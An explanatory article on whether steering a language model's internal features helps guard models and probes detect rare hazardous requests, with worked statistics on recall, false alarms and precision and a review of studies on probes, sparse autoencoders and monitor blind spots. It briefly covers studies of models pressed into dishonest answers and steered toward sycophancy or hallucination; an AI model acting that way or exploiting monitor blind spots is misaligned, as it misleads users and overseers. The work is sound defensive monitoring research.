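# Steering internal features to detect rare hazardous inputs

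## Features, steering and the errors of a detector

Some companies that run large language models check whether incoming requests ask for help with something hazardous, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They may use a guard model, which is a language model trained to label requests or responses as safe or unsafe, or a much smaller classifier attached to the model that answers. In both cases, a language model computes thousands of numbers from each request, and some of those numbers are higher when the content is hazardous. Researchers can change these numbers while the model runs, without changing its weights or the request, a technique called steering. In principle, an operator can use steering to raise the numbers that track a hazard, so that the detector flags requests it would otherwise miss.

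Suppose a detector screens a million requests, of which a hundred are hazardous. Increasing a hazard-related feature's activation will probably make the detector flag more of the hundred, but it may also make it flag more of the other 999,900. Because harmless requests outnumber hazardous ones by about ten thousand to one, even a small rise in the false-positive rate can add far more false alarms than correct detections. An evaluation of any such method should therefore test whether it helps the detector separate hazardous from harmless requests or only makes it flag more of both.

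### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token at each layer. We can picture each list as an arrow, h, in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

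A feature is anything in this space whose value tracks some property of the input. The simplest candidate is a single unit, which is one entry in the list. For example, an image classifier might have a unit whose activation is high whenever a photograph contains flames. But units often don't track a single property. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) inspected 50 random units of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. A feature can also be a direction, which is a weighted mixture of all the units. Its value for a given input is the dot product h·v, the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight.

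A direction is easy to find with labelled examples. For example, a direction for malware requests can be computed by subtracting the average activation over ordinary programming questions from the average over requests for malware. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, built such difference-in-means directions from just 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

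A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features out of a very large stock:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

h ≈ b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ and dᵢ are learned directions, the b terms are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the feature values, which pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Others were active on scam emails and the development of biological weapons. The group noted that it had not shown any of these features to be useful for safety.

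To build a probe, someone first decides what to detect, then labels examples and trains a small classifier on the model's activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to pick out conversations that might lead to significant harm. In one of its high-stakes training examples, someone fears that a hacking demonstration will spread through a whole network, and in a low-stakes one, someone complains at length about where to have dinner. Because the probe reuses activations that the answering model computes anyway, it needs roughly a millionth of the compute that a separate language-model monitor does.

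### Reading, amplifying and gating

There are three things one can do with a feature, and papers on detection and steering do not always keep them apart.

Reading a feature means computing a score from it and leaving everything else alone:

score = w·h

where w holds the weights of a probe, or any other direction. A request has many tokens, so the scores need combining, most simply by averaging. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes of this family that inform how Google screens requests to its Gemini models for cyberattacks. An alarm follows when the score, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, exceeds a set value τ, the alarm threshold. The part of a system that turns activations into a score or verdict is its readout. For a probe the readout is one multiplication and a sum, while for a guard model it is all the layers that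 remain between the activation in question and the word "unsafe".

Amplifying changes the activations before they reach the readout. One version adds a fixed vector:

h′ = h + αv

The other multiplies the value of a feature by a factor g. For a feature from a sparse autoencoder, with value f and direction d, this amounts to

h′ = h + (g − 1)·f·d

Both α and g are called gain here, and their formulas look alike, but they behave differently. Suppose a hazard feature has the value 0.2 on a harmless request and 2.0 on a hazardous one. Adding 3 to the feature yields 3.2 and 5.0, so the gap between the requests stays at 1.8. Multiplying by 3 yields 0.6 and 6.0, which widens the gap to 5.4 but also triples any scatter in the feature, so the wider gap need not mean better detection. Multiplication also leaves the feature unchanged on inputs where it is zero. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with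 Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) used multiplication, with factors between 1 and 5, on features that a language model had labelled as signs of a defect in a photographed object.

Templeton and colleagues used a more drastic method they call clamping, which fixes a feature at a chosen value for every input and every token. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its observed maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping is a good way to learn how a feature affects a model's output, but it causes a problem for a detector. A hazard feature clamped to 10 has that value on both harmless and hazardous requests, so it no longer helps distinguish them.

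Gating applies an intervention to some inputs only:

h′ = h + αv if s(h) > τ, and h′ = h otherwise

where s is some score read from the activations and τ is the gate's own set value. In Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, s is the cosine similarity between an activation and its projection onto a "condition vector" extracted from harmful and harmless prompts. (At some layers the comparison runs the other way, with the gate opening below τ.) The vector v makes the model refuse. Without the gate, a small Qwen model refused even to name two countries that use the euro; with it, the model answered that question and still refused to write a story romanticising suicide. A gate is therefore a detector in its own right, with its own misses and false alarms, and the vector behind it acts on whatever the gate lets through.

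The best direction for detection may also differ from the best direction for steering. Most methods in *AxBench* use a single vector w for both, detecting with h·w and steering with h + αw, but the methods ranked differently on the two tasks. Difference-in-means was among the best detectors, while plain prompting was best at steering. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both, though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the steering result. *CounterSteer* (2026), a defence against instructions hidden in the material a model processes, steers with the difference in means rather than probe weights, on the grounds that a probe finds the direction that best separates two classes, which need not be the direction along which the data actually move.

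### Which model the intervention changes

An operator can steer the screening model itself. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, did this to a guard model called Qwen3Guard. Without steering, the guard flagged 26% of the harmful requests that another model did not refuse. Adding a direction to the guard's activations raised this to 100% on the same requests, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 26%. The main text does not report how often the steered guard flagged harmless requests, so the experiment shows that steering can change a guard's verdicts, but not whether it helps the guard tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

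The other arrangement steers the model that answers and treats its refusal as the alarm. Lee and colleagues do this, as does one of the defences in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026). That defence applies a refusal vector at a later layer when a probe score exceeds 0.3, and a harmless prompt that triggers it counts as a false positive. A false alarm in this arrangement denies a user an answer. An operator can tolerate many more false alarms when a flag only sends the request to a second check, because each one then uses some extra computation but doesn't block the answer.

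Most published work on steering considers neither arrangement and aims instead to change what a model writes. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) defines activation steering as guiding a model to generate target output, and Wu and colleagues use a language model to rate each steered text on how well it incorporates the concept, how well it fits the instruction and how fluent it is. A vector can do well on all three and still push harmless and hazardous requests equally far. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also cites earlier findings that a vector that works on some inputs may weaken, fail or reverse on others. In a detector, this inconsistency could reorder the scores, for better or for worse. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) is closer to detection because it uses steered models to produce harmful examples for training detectors, but the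 steering is applied to the model that generates the training data.

### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of hazardous inputs that a detector flags, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags; many papers write "false positive rate". To estimate it, one runs the detector on a benign pool, a sample of harmless inputs. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are hazardous, in the opening example 1 in 10,000. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are hazardous, and it follows from the other three:

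precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If 100 of a million requests are hazardous, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 90 hazardous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, a precision of about 0.9%. A human reviewer would have to open about 112 flagged requests for each hazardous one. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 1%. Keeping recall at 90% and cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and raise precision to about 47%.

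The first of these cases is close to what real probes achieve. One probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for closer study missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.7% of short harmless coding prompts. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that would give a precision of about 1.3%. The false alarm rate also depends heavily on which harmless inputs one counts. The same probe flagged 6.7% of look-alikes, which are harmless requests, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, that share surface traits with hazardous ones.

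Recall and the false alarm rate both change when someone moves the threshold, so a comparison of detectors needs a measure that does not. One is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold slides from high to low. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one: 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking. Another is the sensitivity d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

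d′ = (mean hazardous score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation

If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, d′ fixes AUROC and also fixes the recall available at every false alarm rate. On that assumption, a million requests with a hundred hazards among them come out like this:

| d′ | AUROC | False alarm rate | Recall | Hazards caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
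| 3.6 | 0.995 | 1% | 90% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 3.6 | 0.995 | 0.01% | 46% | 46 | 100 | 31% |
| 5.0 | 0.9998 | 0.01% | 90% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The first two rows describe one detector at two thresholds. Raising the threshold improves precision but leads to 44 missed hazards. Only the detector in the last row, which has a larger d′, achieves the low false alarm rate without losing recall. This large improvement raises AUROC only from 0.995 to 0.9998, a change that is easy to overlook.

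Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, especially in the far tail, where a threshold for rare hazards has to sit. Karne measured scores along a harm direction inside the language model Gemma-4-31B-IT, in standard deviations of the scores from a pool of 10,000 benign prompts. The threshold that 0.1% of benign prompts exceeded was 3.4, compared with 3.1 for a bell curve.

The same ratio of signal to spread appears in *Steering Awareness* (2025), which studies the separate problem of training a model to report that someone has steered it. The signal there is the added vector αv and the noise is the ordinary variation between prompts, so the ratio is α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ describes how activations vary from prompt to prompt. An added vector of a given size is therefore easier to detect along a direction in which activations normally vary little.

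A detector with a good AUROC can still have low recall at a low false alarm rate. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet it caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false alarm rate of 1%, against 55% for the best language-model monitor they tried. Half of the inputs in their test sets were high-stakes, so nearly 98% of the probe's flags would be correct. If 1 in 10,000 inputs were high-stakes, only 0.4% of its flags would be correct at the same recall and false alarm rate.

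## When a stronger feature improves detection and when it only adds alarms

A detector can catch more hazardous inputs at the same false alarm rate only if its d′ is larger. Whether steering can increase d′ depends on the intervention and on the readout that follows it. The simplest cases, which use a linear readout, can be settled with algebra.

### Adding the same vector to every input

A linear readout flags an input when its score w·h exceeds the threshold τ. If an operator adds αv to the activations of every input, the score becomes

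w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

The last term doesn't depend on the input, so steering shifts every score by the same amount. The inputs keep their order, and AUROC and d′ don't change. The operator could get exactly the same alarms without steering by changing the threshold from τ to τ − α(w·v).

The signal-to-noise ratio in *Steering Awareness*, α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), might seem to contradict this, because it grows with α. But the two classes there are steered and unsteered activations. The paper models the unsteered ones as a bell curve around a mean μ with covariance Σ, and the steered ones as the same curve around μ + αv. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

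αvᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − ½α²vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Only the first term depends on the activation, so the best detector of steering puts a threshold on vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ). This quantity has mean 0 without steering and αvᵀΣ⁻¹v with it, and its variance is vᵀΣ⁻¹v in both cases. Dividing the distance between the means by the standard deviation gives α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to report steering, detection rose sharply with α, as the formula predicts. The model reported none of the injected vectors at α = 0.5, 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2.

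Steering a hazard detector adds the same αv to the activations for harmless and hazardous inputs, so αv cancels from the difference between them. The formula applies here only if we replace αv with the shift that the hazard itself produces.

### Multiplying features when the readout stays fixed

Call that shift δ. It lists how much higher each feature is, on average, in hazardous inputs than in harmless ones. Suppose both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. For a readout with weights w, the definition of d′ then becomes

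d′ = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no weights do better than w = Σ⁻¹δ, and putting those into the formula gives

d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

For independent features this is a plain sum, to which each feature contributes (δᵢ/σᵢ)², where σᵢ is its standard deviation. Tripling a feature triples both δᵢ and σᵢ, so its contribution doesn't change. The same cancellation happens when features are correlated. Multiplying the activations by an invertible gain matrix G turns δ into Gδ and Σ into GΣGᵀ, and

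(Gδ)ᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(Gδ) = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

So no invertible rescaling helps anyone who can choose the best weights afterwards. A gain of zero isn't invertible and can only lose information.

An operator who steers usually leaves the readout alone, however. With w frozen,

d′ = wᵀGδ / √(wᵀGΣGᵀw)

which is also the d′ of a readout that applies the weights Gᵀw to the original features. Amplifying a feature thus amounts to giving it more weight. That helps if the readout gave the feature too little weight for this particular hazard, and it hurts if the weight was already right.

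In a simple example, two independent features each have a standard deviation of 1. The hazard raises the first by 2 and doesn't affect the second, so the second contributes only noise. The readout still weights them equally, w = (1, 1), perhaps because its training covered a broader class of hazards. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so d′ is 2/√2, or about 1.41. At a threshold of 3.29, the false alarm rate is 1% and recall is 18%.

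Tripling the first feature without changing the threshold raises the mean hazardous score from 2 to 6 and the standard deviation to √10. Recall rises from 18% to 80%, and the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 15%. In a million requests that include a hundred hazards, the detector catches 62 more hazards and raises about 139,000 more false alarms. Lowering the original detector's threshold until it had the same 15% false alarm rate would have given 65% recall without steering. Raising the steered detector's threshold to 7.36 returns the false alarm rate to 1% and gives 33% recall. This is better than the original 18%, but the gain is much smaller than the one at the unchanged threshold.

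| Change | Recall, old threshold | False alarms, old threshold | d′ | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 1% | 1.41 | 18% |
| Add 3 to the first feature | 89% | 42% | 1.41 | 18% |
| Triple the first feature | 80% | 15% | 1.90 | 33% |
| Triple the second feature | 34% | 15% | 0.63 | 5% |
| Re-fit the weights to (1, 0) | – | – | 2.00 | 37% |

Tripling the second feature, which is unrelated to the hazard, nearly doubles recall at the old threshold. The detector has become much worse, but someone who looked only at recall would think it had improved.

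Larger gains on the first feature bring recall at 1% false alarms closer to 37% but never above it, because they can at best approximate the re-fitted weights. A gain is more practical than a re-fit when the hazard is rare and labelled hazardous examples are scarce. An operator might need very few examples to choose one feature and one gain, but would need more to re-fit thousands of weights.

### Readouts that ignore or reverse a feature

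Language models sometimes have badly matched readouts. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six open models, before and after the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models had to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts in reverse. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by a further 0.34 on average. On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, probes scored at or near the ceiling in every model. Several models answered this task poorly before post-training, but here post-training improved their answers.

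The choice of threshold can't reverse a ranking. As Laubrock points out, a bias towards answering "human" affects all texts alike and can't make the evidence for "AI" stronger in human texts. In the formula, the ranking reverses when wᵀδ is negative. If the example's readout had weights (−1, 1), d′ would be −1.41, and tripling the first feature would lower it to −1.90. Amplifying a good hazard feature would then push hazardous inputs further below harmless ones.

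Re-fitting can also introduce errors. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, and the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages. A detector re-fitted on one kind of hazardous text may likewise give inverted results on another.

In other cases the activations contain little signal to amplify. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino et al., 2026) studied eight code models on pairs of C programs, one version with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The mean difference in activations between the two versions gave a direction, and the flawed version lay further along it in 87–88% of pairs. But when a probe had to judge a program without its counterpart, AUROC peaked at about 0.65, and a small nonlinear probe did no better. The two versions share an author, a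 style and a purpose, whose effects cancel when we subtract one version's activations from the other's but remain as noise when we have only one version.

If the scores for hazardous and safe inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.65 means a d′ of about 0.54 and a recall of about 4% at a 1% false alarm rate. No choice of gain would improve a linear readout of those activations much beyond this. Melo and colleagues leave open whether a more powerful readout could do better. They also suggest supplying the missing reference, for example by comparing code before and after a proposed edit, which gives the detector information it didn't have.

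### What nonlinear layers change

The layers between a steered activation and a guard model's verdict aren't linear, so a constant push no longer has to move every score equally. Suppose a later layer computes

score = ReLU(f₁ − 3) + f₂

where f₁ tracks the hazard. A harmless request with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5 scores 0.5. A hazardous one with f₁ = 2.5 and f₂ = 0 scores 0, because its f₁ falls short of 3. Adding 2 to f₁ on both requests leaves the harmless score at 0.5 and raises the hazardous score to 1.5, so the order is now correct. The reverse can happen too. If a later unit has a maximum value, a strong push may drive both requests to that maximum and erase a difference that was there before.

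The push added no information about either request. The hazardous one already had a higher f₁, and the later layer discarded the difference. No intervention that applies a fixed function T to the activations h can add information, whatever the shape of the distributions. A detector that reads T(h) is also a detector that reads h, with T as its first step, so it can't have higher recall at a given false alarm rate than the best possible detector on h. Here h must include the activations at every token, because later layers draw on all of them. An operator can still contribute knowledge of which feature matters, which may be missing from a poor readout.

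So a gain in d′ is possible, and Luo, Roads and Love (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found one at moderate gains in an image network. Language models may behave more like the linear case. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, looked at a related decision, whether an assistant should act, for instance by calling a tool. From the hit rate H (recall) and the false alarm rate F they computed

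d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the classes, and a lower c means more alarms of both kinds, or here more tool calls.

Steering five models on 600 examples, half of which warranted a call, moved all five towards calling but changed accuracy by at most four points. Mistral-Small-24B, for instance, went from calling on 37% of examples to 55%, and its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. This result is partly due to the design, because the direction came from a probe of the models' own yes and no answers, correct or not, and the researchers considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value.

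In a second, more convincing comparison, the group used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the sign and strength of steering, and in the same way chose a constant to add to the answer word's score. Adding the constant worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Training on correct labels, by contrast, raised sensitivity. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same type rose by 17 to 24 points, but that gain didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

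### Directions that detect but do not steer

The *AxBench* rankings suggest that a direction can be good for detection and poor for steering. How well a direction separates two classes depends on the activations at one layer, while the effect of steering along it depends on how later layers use it. In the two-feature example, a probe on the first feature has a d′ of 2 regardless of the model's readout. If that readout had weights (0, 1), changing the first feature would not affect the verdict.

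In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction could both detect and correct factual errors. They gave seven models (117 million to 7 billion parameters) 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict from the activations whether an answer would be wrong. They then added the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers at the probe's best layer, just before the first word of the answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

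The group offers two explanations. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or a push at one layer and one position may be the wrong kind of intervention. The experiment can't distinguish between these. The group also didn't test a random direction for comparison or report how often steering changed an answer at all. The probes weren't very good detectors either, with best AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73. In the five larger models, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than the probes did.

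Correcting a trivia answer by steering is also harder than changing a verdict from "safe" to "unsafe", because a direction that marks an answer as wrong doesn't indicate which answer would be right. Steering did change the verdicts of Karne's guard model. The study's zero result is therefore good evidence that a direction useful for reading a model's internal state can be useless for controlling its output, but weak evidence that steering a detector will fail.

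Other work also suggests that a direction that separates examples well may not steer well. *Represented but misread* cites a finding by Torop and colleagues that steering along a direction that discriminates a concept can promote the opposite behaviour. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart positive and negative examples were in activation space and how strongly steering brought out the behaviour. Someone might use a statistic like this distance to pick a direction before trying it, though it differs from d′ because it ignores the spread within each class.

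Detection seems to depend on whether the direction lines up with the computation that follows. In *Steering Awareness*, the Gemma model had learned to report vectors made from differences in means. It reported 91% of vectors from a logistic-regression probe (cosine similarity to the training vectors 0.86), 1% of vectors along the main axis of variation (similarity 0.29), and no random vectors. All of these vectors had the same length.

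### Comparing recall at the same false alarm rate

An evaluator can test whether steering improves separation by running the same benign inputs through the detector with and without steering, and setting a separate threshold for each version that 1% of those inputs exceed. Steering has helped only if the steered detector then catches more hazardous inputs than the unsteered one. Neither the benign nor the hazardous inputs should have been used to choose the steering direction or its strength.

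Two further comparisons show where an improvement comes from. The first is a readout re-fitted on the unsteered activations, using the same labelled examples that went into the steering direction. If it detects hazards as well as steering does, the information was already available, and steering is only one way of reaching it. The second is a random direction of equal length, or preferably several, to check that the effect depends on the hazard feature and not just on disturbing the model by that amount. Dong and colleagues steered sixteen models, and eleven moved significantly towards acting, but only four passed both of the group's controls, which included random directions.

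The test requires a score, but a guard model may return only a word. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) derived a score by comparing the probabilities that a vision-language model assigned to each complete verdict. The photographs showed 65 buildings after earthquakes, 37 of them unsafe. Without steering, the model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the other 28. Zhou then added a "fear" direction, the mean difference between the model's activations on frightening and neutral scenes, none of which showed damaged buildings. With this steering, the model flagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings and 10 of the other 28. A random direction of the same length had no significant effect.

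Steering raised recall from 27% to 76% but lowered d′ from 1.52 to 1.03, and Zhou describes the effect as a shift in the criterion. The fall in d′ is fragile because there were no false alarms before steering. d′ cannot be calculated from zero false alarms, so Zhou used a standard correction that in effect assumes half a false alarm. A single real false alarm before steering would have put the original d′ at 1.03 as well.

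Zhou also made a comparison close to the matched test by lowering the unsteered model's threshold until it flagged 38 buildings, as many as the steered model did. The unsteered model then had a d′ of 0.53, against 1.03 with steering. Steering therefore improved separation in this comparison, despite the lower d′ in the first one. But the published figures imply that the unsteered model caught 25 unsafe buildings and the steered one 28, so the advantage is only three buildings. Both models also flagged more than a third of the buildings that weren't unsafe, and a screen for rare hazards would be useless at that false alarm rate.

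## Finding a feature for a rare hazard and checking what it responds to

An operator has to find a steering direction before testing whether it improves recall at a matched false alarm rate. If the hazard is rare, there may be only a handful of real examples to compute the direction from. The result may also track something that accompanies the hazard, such as the format of the text. Amplifying the direction would then raise false alarms on harmless text in the same format.

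### Three ways to obtain a direction

The simplest direction is the difference of class means, μ₊ − μ₋, the average activation over hazardous examples minus the average over harmless ones.

Training a probe instead finds the weights that classify the labelled examples with the least error, usually by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the ideal weights are the Σ⁻¹δ derived earlier, with δ = μ₊ − μ₋. These weights are smaller in directions where ordinary inputs vary a lot.

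Someone who has a sparse autoencoder can run both sets of examples through it, compute for each feature

gapᵢ = |average of fᵢ on hazardous examples − average of fᵢ on harmless ones|

and keep the features with the largest gaps, either to amplify one of them or to train a probe on a few hundred. The gaps aren't on a common scale, so a feature with large values can outrank one that separates the classes better. Chance is also a problem when examples are few. If 2,000 features are each active on a tenth of ordinary emails, about two of them will be active on all three emails in a sample of three, whatever the emails are about.

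Wu and colleagues used 72 positive examples per concept to compute their difference-in-means directions, while *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* used 128, plus 100 more to tune the steering strength. An operator can also pick an autoencoder feature without any hazardous examples by using a written description of what activates it, as De Santis and colleagues did for defects in photographs. Checking that the description is right still requires hazardous examples.

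A rough calculation shows what a small sample costs. Suppose activations vary equally in k independent directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the hazard shifts the mean by a distance d. A difference of means from n₊ hazardous and n₋ harmless examples then gives

d′ ≈ d² / √(d² + k(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

where the last term is the noise in the two averages. With k = 100 and d = 5, the true direction would have a d′ of 5. Three examples of each class give 2.6, which means 61% recall at a 1% false alarm rate. Keeping the three hazardous examples and adding thousands of harmless ones gives 3.3 and 83% recall. Six of each class would do equally well, so for a difference of means, unlimited harmless data are worth no more than a doubling of both classes. A probe can benefit further, because harmless inputs alone are enough to estimate Σ.

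### Training with a handful of hazardous examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether abundant negatives help in practice. They trained probes to spot spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and to spot dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked a question neutrally and then pressed to give a false answer. They trained each probe on between 1 and 150 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or a fixed 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

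The 13 types of probe included linear probes, probes on 1,024 selected autoencoder features, and a rule that compares an input with the average of each class. The table shows the benefit of the extra negatives, averaged over the five types with the highest AUROC. The third task applies the email probes to spam text messages, which were not in their training data.

| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false alarms |
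|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

When there were few positive examples, the extra negatives improved separation on data similar to the training set. Most of this benefit disappeared on text messages, where recall fell. A probe trained on 1,750 ordinary emails may partly learn what ordinary email looks like.

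I would expect a real hazard to be harder than these tasks suggest.

Tyagi and Heimersheim note that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model. They also kept only emails that the underlying model classified correctly when asked and questions that it had answered correctly without pressure. Probes on larger Qwen3 models generally needed fewer positive examples, though not at every step up in size.

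### Rare concepts that a sparse autoencoder misses

A sparse autoencoder may have no feature for the hazard. It has a fixed number of features, and training adjusts them to minimise the average error over a huge body of text. A feature that is active once in a billion tokens barely lowers that average, so the available features represent more common patterns.

Templeton and colleagues found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for individual coffee shops or street intersections. They suggested that an autoencoder might need a billion features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. So when a feature is missing, the activations may still contain the information, and a probe or a difference of means may find it.

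Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) offered an early remedy in *Decoding Dark Matter* by adapting a general autoencoder to one subject. They started with a small seed of text on the subject, used embedding similarity to retrieve related passages from a large general corpus, and continued training the autoencoder on those passages. For physics, a seed of 9,200 tokens yielded 13.9 million tokens of training text. In another experiment, five short professional biographies yielded 8 million.

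Even within one subject, an average loss favours the commonest patterns. The group therefore also tried a tilted loss,

L(t) = (1/t) · log(average of exp(t·Lᵢ))

where Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i. When t is close to zero, this is the plain average. When t is large, the worst-reconstructed examples dominate, which pushes the autoencoder to represent rare material. The price is that the resulting features give less precise control over individual concepts.

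The physics autoencoder represented more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general text. With the biographies, the researchers used the specialised features to remove gender cues from a profession classifier, and accuracy rose by 12.5% for the group with the lowest accuracy. Repeated passes over the seed text improved results on similar text but worsened them on other text.

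In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) later trained autoencoders only on medical text, about 195,000 exam questions and similar items. These autoencoders explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than general ones did. Neither group tested whether specialised features detect a hazard at a low false alarm rate, and better reconstruction doesn't guarantee it. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that a feature can stay inactive in some contexts because a narrower feature has absorbed part of its role. A hazard feature with this problem would miss hazards. A larger autoencoder doesn't always help either. Tyagi and Heimersheim got worse spam probes from one with 262,000 features than from one with 16,000.

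### Synthetic hazardous examples

When positives are scarce, it is also possible to generate more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o mini between 1 and 10 real spam emails and asked for new ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised recall at a 1% false alarm rate by 10.4 points for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the real emails would have. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, and they suspect that the probes had begun to fit the style of the generated emails, some of which were very similar to one another.

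Models trained to be harmless rarely produce harmful text, so *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* used steering to generate it. The group added a vector for an unwanted behaviour to the activations of OLMo 2 7B while the model answered prompts. The behaviours were hallucination (making up facts), sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), unfaithfulness (contradicting a supplied document) and toxic language. The steered answers then replaced the real positives in the training data of a detector based on Mistral 7B, and the negatives were unchanged. A comparison detector was trained on answers obtained by prompting the model to misbehave. The table shows AUROC on real test examples.

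| Behaviour | Real positives | Prompted positives | Best steered positives | Steered runs better than prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

In the published results, "No steering" refers to the detector trained on the original dataset's real positives, not on positives generated by OLMo without a steering vector. Its result is therefore a ceiling for the steered datasets, and none of them reached it.

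Steering did worse than prompting in most settings. It beat prompting in 41 of 136 runs, including those from a further experiment that steered one layer at a time. The "best steered" column also makes steering look better than it is, because it compares the highest of 28 test scores with a single prompting run. The steered run with the best validation score beats prompting only on sycophancy and unfaithfulness.

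Stronger steering made the behaviour more obvious but usually made the answers more alike. The AUROC of one method's hallucination detector fell from 0.988 at a steering strength of 0.4 to 0.645 at 1.0. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, runs with text that showed the behaviour most clearly tended to produce worse detectors.

The method also needs more real examples than a rare hazard may offer. It used 228 real positives for each behaviour, 128 for the vector and 100 for tuning, and the group didn't report how well a detector trained on only those 228 performs. When the group added steered answers to the full real dataset, rather than replacing the real positives with them, even poor steered answers left the detector about as good as one trained on real data alone.

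If a steered model writes all the synthetic positives and none of the negatives, a detector can succeed by recognising steered prose rather than the hazard. For example, the group found that steering changed the length of answers, which a detector could use as a cue.

### What a direction picks up besides the hazard

Real examples can mislead in the same way. Suppose hazardous training examples raise one feature by 1 because of the hazard and another by 3 because they share a format. Their mean then differs from the mean of ordinary inputs by (1, 3). Along this direction, a hazardous input scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, an ordinary input scores 0, and a look-alike with the same format scores 9. Tripling the combined feature changes these scores to 30, 0 and 27. If the ordinary inputs had shared the format, the difference would have been (1, 0), and the look-alike would score 0.

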